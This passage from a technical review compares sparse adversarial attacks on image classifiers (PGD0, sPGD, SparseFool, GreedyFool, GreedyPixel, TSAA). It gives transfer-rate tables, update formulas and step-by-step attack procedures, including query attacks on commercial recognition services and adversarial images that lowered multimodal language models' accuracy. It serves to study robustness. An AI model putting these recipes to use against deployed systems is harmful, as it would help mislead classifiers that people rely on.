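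Zhong and Liu consider the projected gradient better at refining a mask and the unprojected gradient better at finding new masks, so they run both versions. If the mask hasn't changed for three iterations and the source model still classifies the image correctly, sPGD draws new scores at random. It can perturb up to k pixels throughout the attack, but stops as soon as the source model misclassifies the image.

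### Transfer from Inception-v3

He and colleagues ran PGD0, SparseFool and GreedyFool on 5,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the source. They ran SparseFool and GreedyFool with their published settings, then again with settings that made them change more pixels. The densities are averages over the images.

| Attack | Cap | Density | Source success | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
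| GreedyFool | none | 0.11% | 100% | 2.16% | 5.38% | 1.38% |
| GreedyFool, margin 15 | none | 0.67% | 100% | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| SparseFool | none | 0.26% | 99.90% | 7.34% | 14.24% | 5.04% |
| SparseFool, λ = 10 | none | 0.52% | 100% | 11.76% | 24.50% | 6.96% |
| PGD0 | none | 0.56% | 56.50% | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
| GreedyFool | 10 | 0.55% | 100% | 0.94% | 0.58% | 2.08% |
| GreedyFool, margin 40 | 10 | 18.19% | 100% | 10.67% | 11.24% | 6.67% |
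| SparseFool | 10 | 1.65% | 99.98% | 4.94% | 9.10% | 4.08% |
| SparseFool, λ = 10 | 10 | 12.56% | 100% | 7.99% | 12.63% | 11.40% |
| PGD0 | 10 | 14.54% | 97.89% | 9.70% | 12.73% | 8.16% |

With its published settings and no cap, GreedyFool changed about 98 of Inception-v3's 89,401 input pixels. It fooled Inception-v3 on every image, but it fooled ResNet-50 on only 2.16%. Minimum-size perturbations also rarely transferred in the earlier results with dense attacks.

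The confidence margin, κ, sets how far past the decision boundary GreedyFool pushes an image. With κ = 0, it stops as soon as any wrong class has the highest logit. With κ = 15, it keeps changing more pixels until the wrong class leads the correct one by 15 logits, which makes the wrong class more than three million times as probable on the source model. Transfer to ResNet-50 then rose to 15.09%, but the rise can't be attributed to the margin alone, because GreedyFool also changed six times as many pixels. He and colleagues had to switch off the pruning stage, which would have removed the extra pixels. A test of the margin alone would have to hold the number of pixels fixed.

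Changing more pixels didn't make up for the cap. PGD0 changed 26 times as many pixels with the cap as without it, yet transferred to ResNet-50 less than half as often. The root-mean-square size of the perturbation, used earlier to measure dense attacks, helps explain this. If an attack changes 0.56% of the colour values by 255 each, the size is 255 × √0.0056, or about 19. If it changes 14.54% of them by 10 each, the size is about 3.8. These are upper limits, since few values can move by the full 255.

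On the source model, PGD0 showed the opposite pattern, with success rising from 56.50% without the cap to 97.89% with it. Thousands of small changes that follow the source's gradients evidently fool the source well but transfer less well than a few hundred extreme ones. With the cap, GreedyFool similarly reached a higher margin on the source (40, versus 15 without it) but transferred less often to all three targets.

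Some of the transfer from uncapped attacks may depend little on the source model's gradients. In Liu and colleagues' tests, large random noise also caused many errors, and the uncapped sparse perturbations may not be much smaller than that noise. He and colleagues compared the attacks with one another but not with the same number of random pixel changes at the same strength.

One of their targeted tests adds to this suspicion. They ran uncapped attacks that tried to make Inception-v3 label images "bubble". PGD0 never succeeded on Inception-v3, but VGG-16 labelled 6.50% of the resulting images "bubble", and ResNet-50 did so for 2.25%. Some networks may simply classify scattered extreme pixels as bubbles. GreedyFool succeeded on Inception-v3 for 99.90% of images, but only 0.10% transferred to ResNet-50. When the target was "vulture", neither attack transferred to ResNet-50.

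### A retest on convolutional networks and transformers

Song and Jung repeated the capped comparison in 2026 with ResNet-50 as the source, added sPGD, and tested ten target models. They used 5,000 images, a cap of 10, and settings that brought the average density to roughly 10% to 13%.

| Attack | Density | Source success | Mean transfer, five convolutional targets | Mean transfer, five transformers |
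|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 10.00% | 100% | 18.78% | 6.85% |
| sPGD, projected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 14.46% | 5.65% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 20.27% | 6.93% |
| SparseFool | 12.90% | 100% | 13.67% | 4.58% |
| GreedyFool | 12.72% | 100% | 15.60% | 5.91% |

The numbers look reliable. He and colleagues had also run PGD0, SparseFool and GreedyFool from ResNet-50 under a cap of 10, at densities between 9.7% and 12.7%. On the three targets both studies share, the results differ by less than 3.5 percentage points for every attack.

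On average, convolutional targets were fooled 2.6 to 3 times as often as transformers, but the rates varied widely among them. Unprojected sPGD fooled Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the source model, ResNet-50, on 32.99% of images and DenseNet-161 on 26.08%. Its rate was only about 10% on Inception-v3 and EfficientNet-B6, which are also convolutional. That is not much higher than its 8.13% on Twins-S, the transformer it fooled most often. Similarity to ResNet-50 therefore seems to matter more than whether the target is convolutional. Input size may also play a part, because Inception-v3 usually takes larger images than ResNet-50, and enlarging an image blends each altered pixel with its neighbours.

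Attacks that were stronger on the source model did not necessarily transfer better. In Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 tests, projected sPGD left every defended model with lower accuracy than PGD0 did, but in the retest it transferred worse than PGD0 to all ten targets. A likely reason is that it stops at the first success, while PGD0 keeps raising the loss. Unprojected sPGD also transferred better than the projected version to all ten targets, perhaps because the pixels it selects late already carry large changes. No experiment has tested either explanation.

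SparseFool and GreedyFool had a small advantage in these tests because they changed more pixels on average and have no fixed per-image limit. Zhong and Liu report that both become much weaker when their perturbations are cut to a strict budget. Neither of these transfer comparisons includes JSMA or σ-zero.

### Why transfer looks higher on CIFAR-10

Zhong and Liu's own transfer test gave much higher rates. They changed 20 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and computed the perturbations on VGG11 or ResNet-18, two convolutional networks without adversarial training. For comparison, they ran Sparse-RS, a random search guided by the source model's scores.

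| Attack | VGG11, on itself | VGG11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, on itself | ResNet-18 to VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 53.9% | 28.4% | 33.0% | 37.4% |
| sPGD, projected | 58.0% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 64.9% | 40.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

The source success rates are oddly low. In the same paper's main experiment, sPGD changed the same number of pixels and reduced an undefended ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy. sPGD evidently ran under different conditions in the transfer test, so the transfer results are hard to compare with others. VGG11 also misclassified more of the unprojected perturbations from ResNet-18 than ResNet-18 itself did, so it must be an easy network to fool.

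Still, sPGD's transfer rates of 40.0% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10 are far above the 20.27% that the best of these attacks averaged on ImageNet's convolutional targets, even though sPGD changed only 2% of the pixels. Amplitude probably accounts for much of the difference. The CIFAR-10 attack had no cap on how much it could change each pixel, so its root-mean-square size could reach about 36, compared with about 3.2 for an attack that changes 10% of the values by 10 each.

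There is direct evidence, for the source model only, that amplitude matters when few pixels are altered. Zhong and Liu used sPGD to place an 18 × 18 circle with 208 altered pixels on images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The projected version reduced the network's accuracy to 47.2% with an amplitude cap of 8 and to 9.0% with a cap of 64. When they used a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, raising the cap made little difference because accuracy was already 3.8% with a cap of 8. For transfer, the evidence is He and colleagues' comparison of attacks with and without a cap, but the density also changed in that comparison.

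VGG11 and ResNet-18 are fairly similar convolutional networks trained on the same ten classes, which probably contributes as well. Song and Jung's retest is a fair test of model similarity because they applied identical perturbations to every target, and the rates for unprojected sPGD still ranged from about 5% to 33%.

The effect of image size remains untested. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so one pixel covers a much larger part of the object than it does in an ImageNet photograph. Measuring the effect would require running the same attack on the same pictures at several resolutions, with the cap and density fixed. CIFAR-10 also has far fewer classes, which changes the task's difficulty, and none of these experiments separates that effect from the effect of image size.

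### Thinning out a dense perturbation

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, start instead with a dense perturbation. They compute it with the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeats the single-step attack in small steps, and then try to remove as much of it as possible. Since dense perturbations often transfer and usually change more than they need to, Lin and colleagues expect a sparser version to keep some of that transferability.

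Their attack gives each colour value a weight w, and drops the change at that value if the weight falls below a threshold. It then minimises the sum of two terms:

$$J\big(f(x + \pi(w - \tau/\epsilon) \odot \delta),\, y_{\mathrm{adv}}\big) + \lambda \sum_j H\big(\pi(w_j - \tau/\epsilon)\big)$$

The first term is the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants. π sets negative numbers to zero, and τ/ε is the threshold, where ε is the amplitude limit of the dense perturbation. H is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise, so the second term counts the surviving changes, weighted by λ. Because H has no useful slope, the attack replaces its derivative with a narrow bell curve. A narrower curve makes the count more accurate but the optimisation harder.

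Finally, the attack rescales the remaining changes to keep every colour value valid. Each value can then change by up to its distance from the nearer end of the range, which is at most half the range. The cap on the original dense perturbation no longer applies, so the results should be grouped with those of uncapped attacks.

Lin and colleagues report that their attack is faster, stronger and more transferable than earlier sparse attacks. Their opening illustration tests perturbations of a panda photograph, computed on VGG-16, against VGG-19. Their attack changed 4 colour values, and VGG-19 classified the image as "mink" with 97.9% confidence. BruSLeAttack, a search attack, changed 425 values, and VGG-19 still classified the image as "panda", though with only 13.5% confidence. The dense starting perturbation had also produced "mink", which is consistent with the idea that thinning preserves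 the effect. But this is a single image, and VGG-19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, so transfer between them is among the easiest cases of transfer between architectures. The example isn't enough to show transfer to transformers or even to other convolutional families.

They also used their smallest perturbations to distinguish two kinds of noise. "Obscuring" noise keeps the classifier from recognising the true class, while "leading" noise steers it towards the wrong one. The distinction could matter for transfer. If several networks recognise a panda by the same eye patch, hiding the patch should disturb all of them, whereas a pattern that one network classifies as a mink may not mislead another. He and colleagues' targeted results are consistent with this, since GreedyFool could steer the source model almost every time and the target model almost never. However, He and colleagues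 didn't sort the noise into the two kinds, so this link is only a conjecture.

### Do these attacks overfit the source?

He et al. attribute the poor transfer of earlier sparse attacks to overfitting, which they say occurs because the attacks rely on the source model's gradients for a single image. Song and Jung draw the same conclusion because attacks that succeed almost every time on the source model transfer at most 20.27% of the time.

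A perturbation can exploit features that both networks share and still be too weak to fool the target, so that gap alone doesn't establish overfitting. Stopping at the source's boundary weakens the perturbation, as does the cap. Uncapped PGD0 fooled its source on only 56.50% of images, so its limited transfer can hardly come from fitting the source too well.

Another experiment by He and colleagues is a better test. They trained a network to produce a perturbation for one image at a time, changing 0.47% of the pixels without a cap. It fooled Inception-v3 on 87.07% of images and ResNet-50 on 43.97%. When they trained the same kind of network on the whole ImageNet training set instead, success on Inception-v3 fell to 61.24% and transfer to ResNet-50 rose to 63.76%, at almost the same density. Overfitting to single images would produce this pattern of higher success on the source model and lower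 transfer, and neither the number of pixels nor the cap can explain it.

But the single-image version still transferred twice as often as PGD0, with slightly fewer pixels and the same source model. Single-image attacks can therefore do much better than the usual 10% to 20%, and part of the shortfall must come from how the older attacks search. Using gradients is probably not the specific cause, because Sparse-RS uses none and transferred less often than sPGD in both directions of the CIFAR-10 test, although it also fooled the source models less often.

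Overfitting therefore explains only part of the low transfer, and these experiments don't show how much. For GreedyFool with its published settings, stopping at the source model's boundary is probably the bigger problem, because pushing the attack further raised transfer sevenfold. The evidence for overfitting is stronger for the capped attacks that change more than a tenth of the pixels, because they go well past that boundary, by 40 logits in GreedyFool's case, and still fool other networks only about one time in ten.

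## Combining sparse attacks with transfer-oriented gradients and with queries

The attacks in the previous section take their gradient from one network and one version of the image. An attacker can get better information by computing a gradient that is more likely to transfer to other networks, as researchers have long done for dense attacks, or by querying the target and using its outputs to guide the search. An attack that uses queries no longer relies purely on transfer.

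### Gradients designed for transfer

Most of these techniques modify the iterative fast gradient sign method. Momentum, which dates from 2018, makes the attack follow a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one:

$$g_t = \mu\, g_{t-1} + \frac{h_t}{\|h_t\|_1} \qquad\qquad x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x'_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big)$$

Here h_t is the source model's input gradient at the current image x'_t, α is the step size, and clipping enforces the amplitude cap and the valid range. Dividing h_t by its ℓ1 norm gives every iteration equal weight. The decay factor μ is usually 1, so early gradients count as much as late ones. Momentum builds up in directions that stay consistent across iterations, because those that keep reversing cancel out. The Nesterov variant computes h_t at the point where the momentum would move the image next.

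The other techniques change how the attack computes h_t. Input diversity averages the gradient over altered copies of the image:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(T_i(x'_t),\, y\big)$$

Each T_i randomly resizes, pads or shifts the image. Many implementations draw only one transformation per iteration and let momentum do the averaging.

Variance tuning compares the gradient at the image with gradients at random points nearby, and uses the difference to correct the next iteration:

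$$v_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x'_t + p_i,\, y) - h_t \qquad\qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{h_{t+1} + v_t}{\|h_{t+1} + v_t\|_1}$$

The p_i are random noise images. If the gradient at the image differs from nearby gradients, v_t pulls the next step towards their average.

An ensemble attack averages over networks instead, with f_k as the output of source model k and w_k as its weight:

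$$h_t = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(x'_t),\, y\Big)$$

Recent attacks rely heavily on sampling around the image. The simplest version adds up the gradients at N random points x'_t + p_i. In 2025, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, proposed choosing each point with the help of the gradient from the one before:

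$$\hat{x}_i = x'_t + |p_i| \odot \mathrm{sign}(\tilde{g}_{i-1}) \qquad\qquad \tilde{g}_i = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}_i, y)$$

The distance stays random, but every point now lies in a direction that recently raised the loss. The attack adds up the N gradients and passes the sum to the momentum formula.

Niu and colleagues compared these techniques on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with ResNet-50 as the source, a cap of 16 and ten iterations. The eight targets were three ordinary convolutional networks, two transformers and three adversarially trained convolutional networks.

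| Gradient | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B (transformer) | Mean of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 54.9% | 11.8% | 28.6% |
| Nesterov momentum | 63.1% | 12.9% | 31.1% |
| Variance tuning | 71.2% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Gradient-guided sampling | 95.9% | 60.2% | 79.9% |

Plain random sampling averaged 63.7%, more than twice the rate of momentum alone. This fits the idea that adversarial images transfer better from flat regions of the loss. However, averaging many gradients also suppresses patterns specific to the source model, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The gain takes much more computation, since gradient-guided sampling computes 200 gradients per image and momentum computes ten.

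Input diversity gave a smaller improvement. Random resizing raised the average over the same eight targets and the source from 36.5% to 51.3%, and combining it with gradient-guided sampling raised it to 90.1%.

Niu and colleagues generated adversarial images using an ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-B, then tested them on five multimodal language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models classified 79.2% of the clean images correctly. Their accuracy fell to 74.7% when the attack used momentum and to 47.5% when it used gradient-guided sampling.

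OPS, another sampling attack from 2025, has the highest rate. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 96.1% for OPS and 42.9% for momentum, with ResNet-50 as the source and a cap of 16. Their average covers seven targets and the source model itself.

### Where the gradient enters a sparse attack

A dense sign attack uses only the direction of each gradient component, but a sparse attack also needs the sizes, because they tell it which pixels to change. A transfer-oriented gradient can therefore enter at two points, the choice of support and the choice of values. A simple masked update uses it at both:

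$$s_p = \sum_c |g_{t,c,p}| \qquad\qquad m_t = \mathrm{top}_k(s)$$

$$r_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(r_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big) \qquad\qquad x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\big(x + m_t \odot r_{t+1}\big)$$

The score s_p is the sum of the absolute gradients of pixel p over its three colour channels c. The mask m_t keeps the k pixels with the highest scores, and r stores the perturbation amounts for all pixels. PGD0 and sPGD could use the same g_t in place of their ordinary loss gradients.

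Suppose the attack is allowed to change one grey pixel and computes the gradient on three versions of the image, for example the original and two shifted copies. Pixels A, B and C have the following invented gradients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | −7 | −7 | −2 | 7.3 |

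The attack picks A if it uses only the first version. If it raises A by 10 and the loss is roughly linear, the loss rises by 90 on that version, by 10 on the second and not at all on the third. If the attack uses the average gradient, it picks B, which adds 60 to the loss on every version. B is the better choice if the target responds to the image more like the source responds to versions 2 and 3.

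The order of operations matters for pixel C because its gradients are large but differ in sign. An attack that took absolute values before averaging would choose C, although no single change to C raises the loss on all three versions. Averaging also matters if C is already in the mask, since an attack using only the first version's gradient would raise C's value, while one using the average would lower it.

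Momentum can also correct the choice, but only if the attack can replace pixels it has already selected. If the three columns were gradients from successive iterations, momentum with μ = 1 would select A in the first iteration and B from the second onwards. A greedy attack that never releases a pixel would already have used its budget on A.

Some techniques from dense attacks need adjusting for sparse ones. Blurring the gradient, a common shortcut for averaging over shifts, spreads a single pixel's high score over its neighbours and makes the mask less precise. Resizing the image blends each altered pixel with the unaltered ones around it. The random noise in variance tuning and sampling changes every pixel, so the attack averages over dense changes that exceed its budget. Restricting the noise to the mask would avoid this, but would provide less information about pixels not yet chosen.

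The dense results above show that these gradients find better directions, but not that they rank pixels better, and a sparse attack depends on both.

### How sparse the published combinations are

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Guided Sparse Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Dropout*, combined several transfer-oriented gradients with a mask. In each iteration, their method looks at the 25% of gradient values closest to zero and randomly sets some of them to zero, so those positions receive no update. After ten iterations, it multiplies the perturbation by a mask based on an attention map, which estimates how much each part of the clean image contributes to the source model's recognition of the correct class:

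$$\mathrm{mask}_p = \min\big(1,\; 4a_p(1 - a_p) + a^*_p\big)$$

The attention a_p at pixel p lies between 0 and 1. The 75% of pixels with the highest attention have a*_p = 1 and keep their full change. The rest have a*_p = 0, but a pixel among them with an attention of 0.1 still keeps 36% of its change.

At least three quarters of the pixels can therefore change at full strength. In the 299 × 299 images of these experiments, that is about 67,000 pixels, compared with 894 at a density of 1%. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier attack called adaptive momentum variance keeps even more, the top 90% of pixels. Both are dense attacks that leave the background unchanged, although their papers' titles include the word "sparse".

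Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception-v3 with a cap of 16 and tested them on four adversarially trained networks. Averaged over six base attacks, the injected noise fell by 8.32% and the success rate by 0.34 percentage points. The noise figure averages a fall of about 15.5% in the ℓ2 size with smaller improvements in two image-quality scores, and doesn't include the number of pixels changed. On four undefended networks other than the source, the average success rate fell by about 2.8 points.

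Their control experiment better tests the choice of support. With momentum as the base attack, the method fooled the four undefended targets on 38.4% of images on average. When the researchers replaced the attention mask with a random one covering a similar number of pixels, the rate fell to 31.6%. With ResNet-101 as the source, the rates were 38.9% and 30.6%. So the regions that one network attends to are useful for attacking others. But a random mask also leaves scattered gaps in the pattern, which may explain part of the difference. Choosing a region that covers most of the image is also much easier than choosing 1% of its pixels.

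The quality of the gradient mattered more than the mask. With the same attention-guided method, the mean rate on the four undefended targets was 19.1% with an ordinary iterative gradient, 38.4% with momentum, and 59.0% with both variance tuning and Nesterov momentum. These results are direct evidence that better gradients still help when the attack restricts its changes, though the density here was very high.

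Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of attacked pixels. Success on other networks levelled off only above about 60%, and at 80% it matched the unrestricted attack. Leaving out a fifth of the pixels therefore barely affects transfer, but this may not be true of leaving out 90% or 99%.

They then raised the cap from 16 to 20 to use the room they had gained. Against the adversarially trained networks, the version with variance tuning and Nesterov momentum had a success rate 6.8 points higher than the unmasked attack at a cap of 16, with an ℓ2 size about 5% larger. This suggests that an attacker can do better by perturbing a smaller area more strongly, although the slightly larger ℓ2 size may account for some of the gain.

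Dai and colleagues control something else. Their method discourages a dense attack from pushing so many colour values all the way to the cap, which causes visible speckle. With its relaxation setting at the default of 1, the update is

$$\delta_{t+1} = P_Q\big(\delta_t + \alpha u_t - \alpha v_t\big) \qquad\qquad v_{t+1} = P_1\big(v_t + \beta(2\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t)\big)$$

Here u_t is the direction from any base attack, such as momentum, and P_Q enforces the cap and the valid range. The correction v_t, which is unrelated to the one in variance tuning, accumulates past changes at a rate set by β. P_1 then limits the correction's ℓ1 norm by subtracting the same amount from every entry's magnitude and setting small entries to zero. The correction therefore counteracts the perturbation mainly where it has been largest. This step makes the correction sparse, but the perturbation itself can still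 be nonzero everywhere.

With a cap of 16, the method raised the average success rate of the momentum attack from 42.9% to 44.2%. The root-mean-square size of the perturbation fell from about 11.5 to 8.6, based on the reported signal-to-noise ratios. Dai and colleagues also tried an ℓ1 penalty, which usually favours sparser solutions, and got a success rate of 42.4%. These results show that a dense attack can be made a quarter smaller without losing transfer, but the experiments didn't limit the number of pixels changed.

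Dai and colleagues remark that researchers have mostly tested sparse attacks on the source model and paid much less attention to whether they transfer. The tests in this section don't settle that question. Variance tuning, gradient-guided sampling and OPS could change every pixel, or at least three quarters of them, so their results don't show how often they would transfer if they could change only 1% or 10%. The X-shaped attack comes closer to such a test because it applies momentum and input diversity inside a fixed mask. Some generators also use the source model's gradients to guide them.

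### Searching with queries

Search attacks avoid mismatched gradients because they don't use gradients. One Pixel maintains a population of candidate changes, combines them and keeps those that most reduce the target's confidence in the correct class. Sparse-RS repeatedly replaces some of the chosen pixels at random and keeps the new set if it works better. SparseEvo also evolves a population, but needs only the predicted label. BruSLeAttack uses the target's scores and Bayesian methods to learn which pixels to keep.

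Each trial costs at least one query, and a large image offers a huge number of trials. A source model could reduce the cost by suggesting where to look first. *GreedyPixel*, by Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, does this in four steps:

1. Compute the source model's gradient, add up its absolute values over the three colours of each pixel, and sort the pixels from highest to lowest.
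2. Take the next pixel and try all eight ways of raising or lowering its three colour values by ε. Each costs one query to the target.
3. Keep the best of the eight if it brings the target closer to an error. Otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
4. Continue until the target misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

To judge progress, GreedyPixel uses the target's margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit:

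$$\ell(x') = Z(x')_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z(x')_i$$

A negative margin means the attack has succeeded. Because GreedyPixel accepts only changes that reduce the margin, misleading guidance from the source model wastes eight queries but does not increase the margin.

The query budget also limits the density of the perturbation. With 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel can try 2,500 pixels, about 5% of a 224 × 224 image. On CIFAR-10, 8,192 queries are enough to try every one of the 1,024 pixels once.

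Wang and colleagues tested it with a cap of 4 and a budget of 20,000 queries on 1,000 images from each dataset. They also ran three dense attacks that computed perturbations on the same source model and sent no queries.

| Target | Average queries | GreedyPixel success | Best of three transfer-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 1,997 | 100% | 12.2% |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 6,662 | 84.7% | 48.4% |
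| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 13,152 | 60.0% | 19.5% |
| ViT-B (ImageNet) | 16,096 | 37.8% | 9.0% |

The limited query budget explains most of GreedyPixel's failures. When the limit was raised to 400,000 queries, its success rate on ResNet-50 rose to 99.9%, with an average of 23,003 queries used. A budget of 400,000 is enough to try almost every pixel once, so it no longer meaningfully limits density.

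The transfer-only rates look surprisingly low compared with the earlier dense results. OPS averaged 96.1% in the tests by Dai and colleagues but fooled ResNet-50 on only 16.1% of images here. The cap was 4 instead of 16, and the source was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, instead of an ordinary ResNet-50. Both changes probably lowered the rate. The cap matters for sparse attacks because it limits the perturbation's root-mean-square size to 4, close to the 3.2 of an attack that changes 10% of the values by 10. Even a strong transfer-oriented gradient may therefore achieve little with a perturbation that small.

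Without a cap, GreedyPixel succeeded on at least 99.9% of images against all four targets, averaging 318 to 1,620 queries. BruSLeAttack succeeded on 98.0% to 99.3%, averaging 367 to 1,509 queries. The two attacks weren't tested under the same limit, though. BruSLeAttack could change only 10 pixels per CIFAR-10 image and 50 per ImageNet image, while GreedyPixel averaged 980 queries on ResNet-50, enough to try about 122 pixels.

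### What the source model contributes

Wang and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 test with different rankings and left everything else unchanged.

| Source of the ranking | Average queries | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 7,826 | 86.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 13,152 | 60.0% |
| Swin (a transformer) | 13,242 | 59.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 13,563 | 57.6% |
| Random order | 14,149 | 54.9% |

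The best source model's ranking improved on the random order by 5.1 points, while a perfect ranking would have improved on it by 31.2. ResNet-18's ranking added only 2.7 points, which could be chance with 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, every ranking led to 100% success, but the source rankings needed about 2,000 queries, compared with 2,220 for the random order and 1,510 for the target's own ranking.

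These source models may have been poorly suited to the task. All of them were adversarially trained, while the target was not. Gu and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks attend to different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained sources work better than ordinary ones, but their comparison used a random order in place of a ranking from an ordinary source. A ranking from an ordinary ResNet-18 might agree better with ResNet-50.

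Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of pixel choice. They limited the attack on CIFAR-10 to a fixed share of the pixels and ranked the pixels using either the target or a source model. In both cases, they used queries to the target to set the values.

| Share of pixels allowed | Target's own ranking | Source model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.3% | 29.9% |
| 30% | 90.3% | 86.1% |
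| 50% | 98.6% | 97.6% |

When the attack may change half the pixels, selecting them with the source network instead of the target hardly affects the success rate. At 10%, selecting them with the source reduces successes by about two fifths, even though the pixel values are still fitted to the target. A pure transfer attack would have to take the values from the source too. The drop at 10% supports the concern that small differences between networks in which pixels matter harm sparse attacks more than dense ones. However, the cap on the change to each pixel was 4, and a larger cap might narrow the gap because fewer well-chosen pixels would then be enough.

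### Why success with queries is not evidence of transfer

GreedyPixel's success rates can't be read as transfer rates. The source model only provides the order in which to try changes, while the target's scores determine which changes are kept and their direction. With a random order and no source model, the attack still succeeded on 54.9% of images, so the source ranking accounts for at most 5.1 points of the 60.0% success rate on that target.

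Querying the target gives an attacker a large advantage, even if each query only reveals whether the image fooled it. If each perturbation has an independent 10% chance of fooling the target and the attacker can try 20 per image, at least one will succeed on about 88% of images, with no improvement in the transfer rate of each perturbation. In practice, perturbations for the same image tend to fail together, so the gain would be smaller.

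Query-based attacks are still a realistic threat. Wang and colleagues attacked image-recognition services from Google and Amazon with 400 queries per image, enough to try 50 pixels without a cap. In their examples, the service's confidence in the correct label fell sharply, sometimes to zero. These individual examples don't establish a success rate, and limiting or monitoring queries could make the attack harder.

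To measure whether a search attack transfers, an evaluator has to run the search against one network and then submit the finished image once to another. Zhong and Liu tested Sparse-RS this way on CIFAR-10. The equivalent test for GreedyPixel would use a third network that was not used to rank the pixels or to answer queries.

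## Generators that learn sparse perturbations from many images

A generator attack moves most of the computation to a training stage. In this stage, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker adjusts the generator's weights θ so that its perturbations raise the source model's loss on average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_s(x + G_\theta(x)),\, y\big)$$

Here f_s is the source model and G_θ(x) is the perturbation that the generator outputs for image x. The attacker needs the source model's gradients only during training. If the generator receives a fixed block of random noise instead of an image, it produces a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image.

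Early generators altered almost every pixel. The Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack (TSAA), by He and colleagues, was designed to alter only a few.

### From image to perturbation

TSAA's generator has one encoder and two decoders. The encoder has three convolutions that move their filters two positions at a time. Each halves the grid's width and height, so a 224 × 224 image shrinks to a 28 × 28 grid. Each position in this grid summarises a region of the image. The encoder also has six residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input. Each decoder then enlarges the grid back to the image's size.

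The first decoder outputs three numbers per pixel, one for each colour. TSAA multiplies them by the amplitude cap ε to get r. The second decoder outputs one number per pixel, ϱ, between 0 and 1. If ϱ is above 0.5, TSAA rounds it to 1 and changes the pixel. Otherwise, TSAA rounds it to 0 and leaves the pixel alone. These zeros and ones form the mask m, and the perturbation is the product δ = r ⊙ m. Since the mask has only one entry per pixel, a selected pixel can change in all three colours.

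*Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already split the perturbation of a single image into positions and values. TSAA uses the same split inside a network that has to work for every image. Both decoders take the same encoded image as input, so training can fit the positions and values to each other.

### The three losses

The adversarial loss is the one that Carlini and Wagner used:

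$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \max\Big(f(x+\delta)_y - \max_{i \ne y} f(x+\delta)_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This is the same margin that GreedyPixel tracks, except that it can't fall below −κ. He and colleagues set κ to 0, so the loss reaches zero as soon as the source model misclassifies the image, and pushing the image further past the decision boundary doesn't lower it further.

The sparse loss is the ℓ1 norm of the mask, which equals the number of changed pixels once every entry is 0 or 1. The quantization loss, ‖ϱ − m‖₂, measures how far the second decoder's output is from its rounded version. Training minimises a weighted sum:

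$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_s \|m\|_1 + \lambda_q \|\varrho - m\|_2$$

The weight λ_s is the amount each changed pixel adds to the total loss. At λ_s = 0.0001, a thousand changed pixels add 0.1, as much as a tenth of a logit in the adversarial loss. The attacker has to try different values of λ_s and see how many pixels the trained generator changes, because the density can't be set directly.

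### Why the penalty applies to the mask

He and colleagues tried a simpler design that drops the second decoder and penalises the ℓ1 norm of δ itself, but the generator changed 82.88% of the pixels.

As with other attacks that minimise ℓ1, the generator can reach a low ℓ1 norm by making many tiny changes, so its perturbations may not be concentrated in a few pixels. A network's output is also rarely exactly zero, and even a change of 0.01 counts as a changed pixel. Rounding the tiny changes to zero afterwards could remove enough of the perturbation to make the attack fail.

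A penalty on the mask is the same for every selected pixel, whether it changes by 1 or by 100. Selecting few pixels and changing them strongly therefore fools the source model with the lowest penalty.

This works only if every mask entry is 0 or 1. With fractional entries, the generator could set m to 0.1 and r to 100 at some pixel, which changes the pixel by 10 but counts as only a tenth of a selected pixel. TSAA therefore has to round the mask, but rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradients can't pass through it to the second decoder.

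### Random rounding during training

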